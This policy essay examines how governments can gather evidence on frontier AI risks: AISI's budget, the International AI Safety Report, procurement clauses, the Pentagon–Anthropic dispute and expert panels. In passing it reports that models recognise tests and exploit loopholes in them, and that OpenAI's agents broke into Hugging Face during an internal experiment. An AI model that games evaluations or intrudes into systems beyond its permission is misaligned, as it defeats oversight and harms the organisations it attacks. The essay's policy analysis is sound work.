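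Such a demonstration shows that a model can deceive its user, but not how often it does. A week later Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that the government thought the misuse risk from existing models was relatively low, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). His main worry was the next generation of models, due in 2024. The taskforce had given ministers vivid examples of what could go wrong, but it had not yet tested those next-generation models.

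Clifford also gave a good reason for the state to employ its own testers. Companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for the most extreme dangers. A government can share that knowledge with its own staff without giving it to a developer.

### AISI's money and staff

Shortly before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent institute, AISI. By spring 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026).

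DSIT (2025) had planned to give AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2%, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Over the same period, AISI would have to test increasingly capable models for more kinds of failure.

The government changed course in October 2026, after AISI had temporarily lost early access to American models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. If AISI spent this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. New staff would need time to become useful, so the increase will probably help with the 2028 summit more than with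 the Geneva one.

An established institute can advise ministers quickly. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree on AI safety and oversight.

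The government published the letter that same day, but AISI has not always been so open. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records that AISI released its first public analysis of trends across its tests on 18 December 2025. Until then, AISI had published some individual evaluations but shared its results mainly with government and the companies concerned, and unpublished results are of little use at an international summit.

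AI minister Kanishka Narayan made a historical argument for this kind of spending in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports paying for expertise, but AISI is in a weaker position because it has no legal right to test models comparable to the inspectors' right to enter mills.

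### The American and European bodies

Budget figures support Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded body of its kind. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISSI was then called, up to $10 million for 2024. AISI's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is roughly eight times as much. However, the figures are two years apart, and CAISSI's budget does not cover all American testing. The National Security Agency, whose budget is secret, is also involved.

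The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. The office also enforces the AI Act, coordinates policy and promotes innovation, so this total isn't directly comparable with the size of AISI's technical staff. Only one of its five original units dealt specifically with the safety of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts as testers, but it needs enough specialists of its own to choose them and to recognise a poor report.

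A smaller country can test models without matching these budgets. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it. In November 2024, AISI also released dozens of evaluations that anyone can run. A Swiss team of only a few specialists could use these to test publicly available models before the Geneva summit. The team would also need some unpublished tasks, because models may recognise the published ones.

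### Grants and bounties

Some problems are too hard for a testing team to solve between two model releases. For example, nobody yet knows how to correct an evaluation for a model's awareness that it is being tested. A grant can pay a university group to work on such a problem for several years without the government having to employ the researchers.

AISI reports more than £15 million in grant funding. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The project's backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026.

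Grants are a poor way to get evidence by a fixed date. A funder has to write a call for proposals, wait for applications and choose among them before the work starts, and the research may then fail. A grant awarded in January 2027 would be unlikely to produce a reliable new evaluation method by June, though it could pay for a group to finish a nearly complete project sooner.

A bounty pays for a finished result. In November 2024, AISI offered bounties for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for scaffolds that help a model carry out long tasks. These paid for tools that AISI could use on many models, unlike bounties for flaws in a company's product. Bounties suit problems where a good answer is easy to recognise. They work less well for biological risks, because a government would not want an open competition to write tests about dangerous viruses.

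### A testing industry and AI verification

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) set out plans for a private industry that checks AI systems, including an £11 million innovation fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thought it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The fund is about 1% of what the industry already adds each year, so the industry's growth will depend far more on customer demand. Most customers will want to know whether a particular product works, and meeting that demand may do little to develop tests for the gravest risks.

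The government has also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed, tested and assessed. For example, a regulator might use records from a data centre or its chips to confirm a developer's figure for training compute, without seeing the model's design. The Cabinet Office announced the support on 12 October 2026 without naming a sum, and said that details would follow "in the coming months".

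Such methods would be especially useful for an international agreement, because neither the US nor China is likely to accept a limit on AI development unless it can check that the other is complying. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI work with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop a research programme on verification or on tracing the actions of AI agents. ARIA funds ambitious, high-risk research and has more room for a large project, with a planned budget of £220 million in 2026/27. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not want AISI to become a research funder, because managing grants would take up the time of its scarce technical staff. AISI already runs grant programmes, so it would have to hand some of that work to others.

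### The International AI Safety Report

A government can also pay experts to assemble what researchers already know. At Bletchley, ministers from 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report before the next summit. Clifford told MPs that the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, had inspired the idea. Governments would nominate experts from outside government, mostly academics, so that all the countries could take part equally.

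Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair the International AI Safety Report, and AISI supplied the secretariat. An interim edition came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. According to AISI, it involved representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers considered these comments but had the final say. The nominating countries listed in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include China, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates,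 but not the US.

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. This is slow and tends to soften the wording, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown afterwards. Bengio and colleagues did not need this approval, so they could publish annually and write what they thought the evidence supported. However, no government has to accept their conclusions, and their report makes no policy recommendations.

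The 2026 edition says reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

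A review relies on existing research, so it cannot fill gaps in that research or include an alarming test result that a developer keeps secret. The review also goes out of date quickly. The February edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By September, GPT-6 Astra had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

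The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on frontier risks, partly because a new UN scientific panel covers AI more broadly. It still discusses jobs and human autonomy, but critics who thought the Bletchley summit neglected discrimination will find less on that subject than before.

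There is little sign that the report has changed what summits decide. The interim edition came out too close to the Seoul summit to have influenced the developers' commitments much, though officials may have seen drafts. The first full edition appeared weeks before the Paris summit, where the host government emphasised investment. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition that acknowledged "significant evidence gaps", yet the governments' declaration in New Delhi left out frontier AI.

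The report has probably been more useful between summits. RAND Europe, for example, used the 2026 edition to build its crisis exercises for European officials. The report also gives countries without a testing body a reliable account of the evidence, one that no single company or government controls. If a third edition appears in February 2027, the Swiss hosts will have four months to turn its main findings into questions for ministers, such as which dangerous capabilities each government can test for itself.

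### Access, pay and independence

Public money can pay for testers, but a developer or its government can still deny them access to a model. Despite its large budget, AISI had its access interrupted for 17 days, starting in September 2026. During such a gap, a funded institute can still study models that are already on sale or have publicly downloadable weights, but this evidence often comes too late to warn people before a release.

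Pay is another constraint. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that recruiting leading researchers was the taskforce's hardest challenge, and that it could compete with companies "on mission" but not on compensation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI still pays less than the private sector but has attracted excellent people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which is good evidence that lower pay has not prevented recruitment. Lower pay may still make it hard to keep people, since each year at AISI makes a researcher more valuable to a developer.

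This movement of staff can also weaken a tester's independence. The taskforce hired people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI because few others had worked on frontier models. A researcher who hopes to return to one of these companies has a reason not to offend it. The taskforce applied the civil service's usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving government. Stricter rules, such as a long ban on working for developers, would protect independence better but make recruitment even harder.

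Developers' contributions to public projects create a more direct conflict of interest. In October 2026 the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The conflict is milder than it would be at AISI, because the lab's purpose is not to judge AI models. But if its scientists discovered that one of these models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, they would have to report a problem with a major supporter's product.

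The same concern applies to the Alignment Project, which AISI leads and developers help to fund. The developers' money pays for research that might not otherwise happen, and a government could reduce the risk by keeping companies out of decisions about grants and publication. For testing, a safer rule would be for the state to pay for all use of the models. That could be expensive, since £200 million in credits is more than three times AISI's planned annual budget.

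## Conditions in government contracts

Governments also buy AI models, and they can refuse to sign a contract until the developer provides evidence about their risks. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for its hospitals could ask for the developer's cyber test results, a recent audit report, notice of serious incidents, or permission to run its own tests. A developer that refuses loses the sale. These conditions seldom need a new law, because governments have wide freedom to set the terms on which they spend money.

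### How a condition reaches the developer

A contract condition often starts as guidance from a central office on what agencies should ask for. Each agency then turns the guidance into instructions for the officials who sign its contracts. In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo on buying large language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The following May, the Department of Energy (2026) gave its contracting officers mandatory instructions based on the memo.

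The agency then invites bids, which is probably the best time to ask for evidence, since several companies want the contract and none knows what its rivals will disclose. The contract can also cover later events, for example by requiring the developer to give notice if it weakens a safeguard. After signing, the agency has less influence until the contract comes up for renewal, and perhaps not much then if its staff have built their work around one model. OMB told agencies to add its terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before using an option to extend them, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, still thought the memo subjected existing contracts to too little scrutiny.

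Governments often buy a model from a company other than its developer. The Pentagon, for example, used Anthropic's Claude through partner platforms, and defence contractors built it into their own products. The agency's contract is then with a reseller, cloud provider or contractor, which has to include any condition meant for the developer in their own agreement, a step procurement lawyers call a flowdown.

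Conditions in a government contract may not reach a model's developer if another company signed the contract. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, published a draft clause for AI contracts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its duties would have applied to developers that had not signed the main contract. Industry objected. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely accepted this. Under the final clause, a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data.

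GSA's clause is a sensible way to protect data, but it is poorly suited to learning about models. Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon or its contractors and cannot see what officials type into it. Under a clause like GSA's, a developer in that position might have no duties to the buyer, even though it knows more about the model than anyone else in the supply chain. An agency that wants test results should therefore specify what the developer must provide.

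Intermediaries can also change a condition as they pass it on. When the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in 2026, its contractors had to certify that they did not use them. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reported that agencies, and even offices within one agency, sent out materially different demands. If a government collected safety evidence this way, it would get answers to different questions and could not easily compare them.

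### What American and British buyers ask for

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a deviation from the agency's normal purchasing regulation and will apply until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may also add the clause to existing contracts. It overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

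The table separates the parts of the main American rules that could reveal a model's risks from the parts with other aims.

| Rule | What could reveal risks | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's memo, which expires in December 2027 | Model cards and, in some cases, evaluation results and information about training | Factual accuracy and political neutrality |
| GSA's clause | The government's right to run automated tests, including for safety, and notice within seven days if guardrails become materially weaker | Protecting government data and limiting foreign control |
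| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term | Nothing | Removing developers' restrictions on military use |

Under OMB's memo, agencies mostly request documents that developers already publish, so an agency could receive everything on OMB's basic list and learn nothing new about whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Agencies can request more, but OMB told them not to require sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. Hickok criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

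GSA's testing right is more valuable because officials can choose the tests. The clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", the last of which could include a cyber evaluation. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time. But a customer normally gets the finished product with its safeguards on, so a failed attack may show only that the model refused. Most purchasing officials would also need help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to design such a test.

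The clause's strictest deadline is 72 hours, for a contractor to report a material violation of the clause, but most of the clause concerns data rather than dangerous capabilities. A developer would probably not violate it if its agents broke into another company during an internal experiment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 has governed most public purchases since February 2025. It sets out how public bodies choose suppliers, but those bodies decide what to ask about an AI model. A government policy note issued that month suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The answers help officials compare bids fairly and protect confidential information, but officials learn little from them about what a frontier model can do.

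Participants at the Bletchley summit had wanted more from procurement. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells noted that the summary of one roundtable called it "an opportunity to put into practice how we will evaluate and use technology". But when the UK government turned its taskforce into AISI, it gave the institute the safety research and left the search for public-sector uses of AI with the science department's policy staff. Sanchez-Graells thought this showed that the government was unwilling to monitor its own use of AI.

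It also separated the people who test models from the people who find uses for them. Ministers could reconnect the two groups by requiring any developer that sells to a British department to give AISI early access to its next model. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop sending AISI their models in September 2026, such a term would have given them a contractual reason to continue, though perhaps not a strong enough one.

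### Audits and insurance as conditions of sale

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an independent audit before they buy AI services for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. They see this as a middle way between requiring every developer to be audited and doing nothing. The contract would specify the level of assurance, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor needs. Otherwise, a bidder could meet the requirement with a friendly consultant's review of its privacy policy.

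A ministry buying a hospital chatbot might ask for a level 2 audit of the developer's information security and defences against misuse, done by an accredited auditor within the past year. The audit would cover the company as well as the chatbot, including how the company protects its model weights and uses AI internally, so the ministry could also learn about risks from models it isn't buying.

Few organisations can do such audits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can supply encourages them to cut corners. A government could start with its largest contracts and accept level 1 audits for a year or two. It should also expect to pay some of the cost of the audits, since bidders will add the auditor's fee to their price.

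Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require explicit insurance cover for AI-related risks, under either a general or a specialised policy. A supplier could no longer rely on an old policy that doesn't mention AI and might not pay out. To get cover, the developer would have to satisfy an insurer, which might ask for an audit.

The insurance requirement would probably reveal less than the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the operational risks of using AI and much less for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might examine closely how often the hospital chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because patients would bring claims. It would have little basis for pricing the risk that the same developer's next model helps someone make a biological weapon.

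### How much a government's custom is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It gave OpenAI a contract with the same ceiling that summer. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be only 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue:

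$200 million / $50 billion = 0.004

OpenAI earns that much in about a day and a half. A ceiling is also the most a government may spend, so actual spending can be far lower.

A buyer's influence under such a contract depends on how much the condition costs the developer. Sending officials an existing test report costs almost nothing, so even a small contract may be enough. But suppose the buyer demands a safety review that delays a new product that would bring in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, or about $14 million a day. After 15 days, the company would have lost more revenue than the whole contract could bring in. A government acting only as a customer can therefore expect to get documents, notices and access to the product it is buying, but it will struggle to get a release delayed.

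Developers seem to value government customers for more than the revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. It presumably expected other benefits, such as future sales, influence or a reputation for reliability. A bank, for example, may feel safer using a model that defence officials trust.

Security clearances are another attraction. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance let it support classified projects, which a rival without one could not easily do. Access to this market comes with testing. Pentagon staff and the cloud providers each evaluated a new Claude model before the Pentagon put it into operational use, without Anthropic's supervision.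 Through procurement, the Pentagon already has something close to the access AISI negotiates for. However, the findings stay inside the Pentagon, and they concern models made for national security users, which have fewer safeguards than the commercial versions.

Other buyers may also copy a government's terms. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause when they renew their contracts. Zava especially recommends its combination of notice of model changes, access to the replacement model and tests by the buyer. If many companies did this, developers would find it easier to offer the same terms to everyone. But Zava is one blogger, and admits that a private buyer lacks GSA's bargaining power.

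### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its contracts to remove a developer's own safety limits. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put a similar term into all its contracts for AI services.

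Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic was the first American company to receive one.

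The Pentagon argued that the government, not a software supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool within the law. It also described Claude as a black box that a hostile company might alter or disable during a war. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which would have given it a say in military operations.

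Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it, and had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for disagreeing publicly.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She noted that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the Pentagon was free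 to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk in the Pentagon's systems (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

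On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

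The majority reasonably argued that a commander should not depend on a tool whose supplier may object to its use. That justifies buying a different tool, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Lin's ruling is more convincing than the majority's on whether anyone really feared sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges also worried at the hearing that AI models are unpredictable. That worry applies to every developer's models, so it is a better argument for testing all of them than for excluding one.

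The dispute also shows how much leverage a government can have when it influences other buyers. Anthropic did not give way, although the Clearinghouse says the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its agreement with the Pentagon.

For a government trying to identify risks, the treatment of Anthropic's warnings is the most worrying part. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Buyers should want suppliers to volunteer such information. If a supplier that says its model is unfit for some use can be blacklisted, the next supplier has a reason to stay silent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a trade association that had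 supported Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Civilian agencies nearly adopted a similar term. An early draft of GSA's clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA withdrew that wording in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A government that wants both evidence and freedom of use could promise in the contract not to penalise a supplier for disclosing a model's limits, while remaining free to buy from someone else.

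### What procurement cannot reach

A contract gives a government no rights over a developer that does not want its business. Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers do not sell to governments, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise outside customers. Developers that do sell to governments may offer them only some of their models. If a ministry buys a cheap model to summarise letters, with the right to test it, the ministry learns nothing from those tests about the same company's most capable model.

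Contract conditions are even harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so no customer could have tested it as part of a purchase. A buyer could require an audit of the whole company or notice of any serious incident, including those in research. These terms are much more demanding than a report on the product for sale, so the buyer would need more bargaining power than a single $200 million contract provides.

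An open-weight model from abroad may have no seller. Hugging Face's staff could run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own computers without negotiating with its developer, and so could a hospital or a criminal. A contractor that supplies such a model to a government can promise to test it but cannot make the developer hand over its records. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, told GSA that passing duties down to open-weight developers was unworkable (comments summarised in PSC, 2026). GSA's final clause exempts fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from meeting its foreign-control requirements through the flowdown of duties, but it does not exempt models for which only the weights are public.

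A government would learn more about models with publicly available weights by downloading them and having its own testers examine them, which requires neither a contract nor the developer's consent.

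## How the levers compare in feasibility and effect

Most ways of finding risks, apart from testing open-weight models, need somebody's agreement. The table compares the levers on information, consent, lead time and cost. It lists them roughly in order of how much useful evidence each could produce within about six months.

| Lever | Information it yields | Consent needed | Lead time | Main cost or distortion |
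|---|---|---|---|---|
| State testing by agreement | Test results that officials can repeat | The developer's, and sometimes its home government's | Weeks for an existing team, about 18 weeks for a new one | Tens of millions of pounds a year at AISI's scale; testers need the developer's goodwill |
| Request to developers | Policies, or test results if the government asks for them | The developer's | Less than two months | Very cheap; companies choose what to tell |
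| Safe harbour for researchers | Flaws in products already on sale | The developer's | Weeks | Very cheap; criminals may pose as researchers |
| Voluntary audit | Whether a company's safety claims are true | The developer's | About 11 weeks for one question at one company | Few qualified auditors; the developer can often redact the report |
| Contract condition | Documents, notices and tests of the product on sale | The seller's | Weeks or months, depending on when a contract comes up | Higher prices; suppliers may hide a model's limits if candour costs them sales |
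| Incident-reporting law | Failures that have already happened | A legislature's | A year or more, then days for each incident | Narrow definitions miss near misses |
| Disclosure law | Frameworks and model reports from every covered developer | A legislature's | About 18 months from passage to force in New York | Vague frameworks are legally safest |
| Legal power to test | Access that a developer cannot lawfully refuse | A legislature's | About five years from proposal to enforcement in the EU | Developers may keep models out of the country |
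| Mandatory audit | Regular checks on every large developer | A legislature's | Up to 18 months or more after enactment under the FRONTIER Act | Auditors cut corners if demand exceeds supply |
| Research grants | New testing methods | Nobody's outside government | A year or more | The research may fail |
| Liability and insurance | Audit results, if insurers ask for them | Courts, insurers and often a legislature | Several years | Weak incentives to prevent the largest harms |

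State testing comes first because it produces the best evidence and an established team works fast, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A country with no testers should start by asking developers for test results, which requires little more than a precise letter.

Without the summit deadline, the ranking would be very different. A legal power to test would move to the top, because a developer could not withdraw from testing when its home government objected. Grants would also move up, because testers still have no reliable way to correct for models that recognise when they are being tested.

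Voluntary levers miss the companies that don't take part. Stelling and colleagues checked whether 18 developers had kept their Seoul promises and found that 12 had published a safety framework. A government relying on the promises would have learned nothing from the other six. Some of those six may have had fewer staff, but a company with bad results has more reason than others to stay silent, so the six could account for more than a third of such results.

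### What American experts expected

This ranking rests on few cases, but expert panels can partly check it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran online in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed how much each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would encourage developers to act in ways that make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely.

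The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them than at the start. They found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and stricter measures the least, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus on the more promising measures that don't need federal involvement. They suggest that well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers could fix some of the shortcomings soon.

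Those conclusions fit the upper half of the table well, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. The panel had only 24 people, so three of them changing their answers can move a result by 12.5 percentage points. By comparison, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts for their ranking of AI risks. All 24 panelists were based in the US, so their doubts about feasibility mostly concern US federal politics. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass a bill that would fail in Congress.

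President Trump revoked the 2023 order on reporting during the two months when the panel was answering, which may have deepened its pessimism. Another explanation is that the experts read one another's arguments between rounds and found the more pessimistic ones convincing.

The bigger problem is that the RAND panel answered a question about preventing catastrophe, while a government preparing for a summit is trying to find risks. A mandatory standard might make models safer without telling officials anything new, and a mandatory audit might uncover a serious flaw that nobody then fixes. The panel's low opinion of mandatory audits is therefore only modest evidence against using them to find risks. Its high opinion of incentives to find and disclose risks is more relevant, because those incentives are directly about finding risks.

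Mandatory measures now look more feasible than they did to the panel, which answered about 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Illinois now requires yearly audits, and the US government showed with Fable 5 that it can take a model off the market.

The forecast about federal legislation has been right so far, though. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House made its scheme for testing models' hacking ability voluntary, even though it finalised the scheme only weeks after AI agents had breached real companies. If those breaches did not lead to a compulsory scheme, a summit probably won't either.

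### What European experts wanted

A European panel was much less favourable to voluntary measures. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 experts to a two-round study in mid-2024, and 29 took part in at least one round. Most were academics, EU policymakers or think-tank and NGO staff. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. The study was a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreements rather than build consensus, and the second round admitted new experts, so it can't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

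The panel wanted many things that it did not expect to get. For example, 86% thought it desirable that robust instruments of global AI governance exist by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation.

Eighty percent of respondents disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, while 10% agreed. One respondent said that self-regulation had already failed in the UK, where developers had promised early access for testing but not provided it. That complaint was fair in mid-2024, became less fair as AISI's access improved, and became somewhat fairer again in September 2026.

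The two panels disagree less than it seems because they answered different questions. The Americans picked the most promising of several measures they mostly doubted, while the Europeans judged whether policy should rest on one of them. Someone could consistently think voluntary standards are the best option this year but a bad basis for policy over the next ten years. The shortage of industry respondents probably also made the European result more lopsided.

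The most useful European finding for choosing levers comes from Ojanen and colleagues, who asked how important six factors were for keeping the EU's AI rules workable as the technology changes. Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities came first, with 12 of 18 respondents calling this very important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last. This supports funding officials before, or at least alongside, writing new rules for them to enforce.

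### How ready governments are

Few governments have the arrangements that several of these levers need. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Researchers at two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the work. They put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, and the top two tiers mean it has "relatively stable arrangements". The right-hand column converts the shares into numbers of countries.

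| Arrangement | Share with relatively stable arrangements | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% | At least 10 |
| Red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | At most 9 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% | At most 7 |
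| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter | About 6 |

Governments have evidently found it easier to write rules than to build ways to test models and learn from failures. The 13 high-income countries were ahead overall.

These percentages probably make governments look better than they are. The assessment counts the work of companies, research institutions and the public as well as ministries, so a country with good university testers may score well even if its government has no right to see a model. An arrangement can also be stable without being very good, since at least ten countries have independent verification but nobody has a settled method for auditing the most serious risks. On the other hand, the assessment relies on public information, so it will miss secret work such as the National Security Agency's.

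Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Baidu, contributed to the study, but World Internet Conference warns against reading it as a ranking of countries. The 24 include the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, but not Switzerland, the next host, so the study gives no direct evidence about how ready Switzerland is.

A reporting duty does not ensure that companies report incidents. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the EU's law requires may be part of the reason. A country that copies the duty should therefore settle the definitions first, or it may join the quarter with stable arrangements and still receive no reports.

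### A timetable to Geneva

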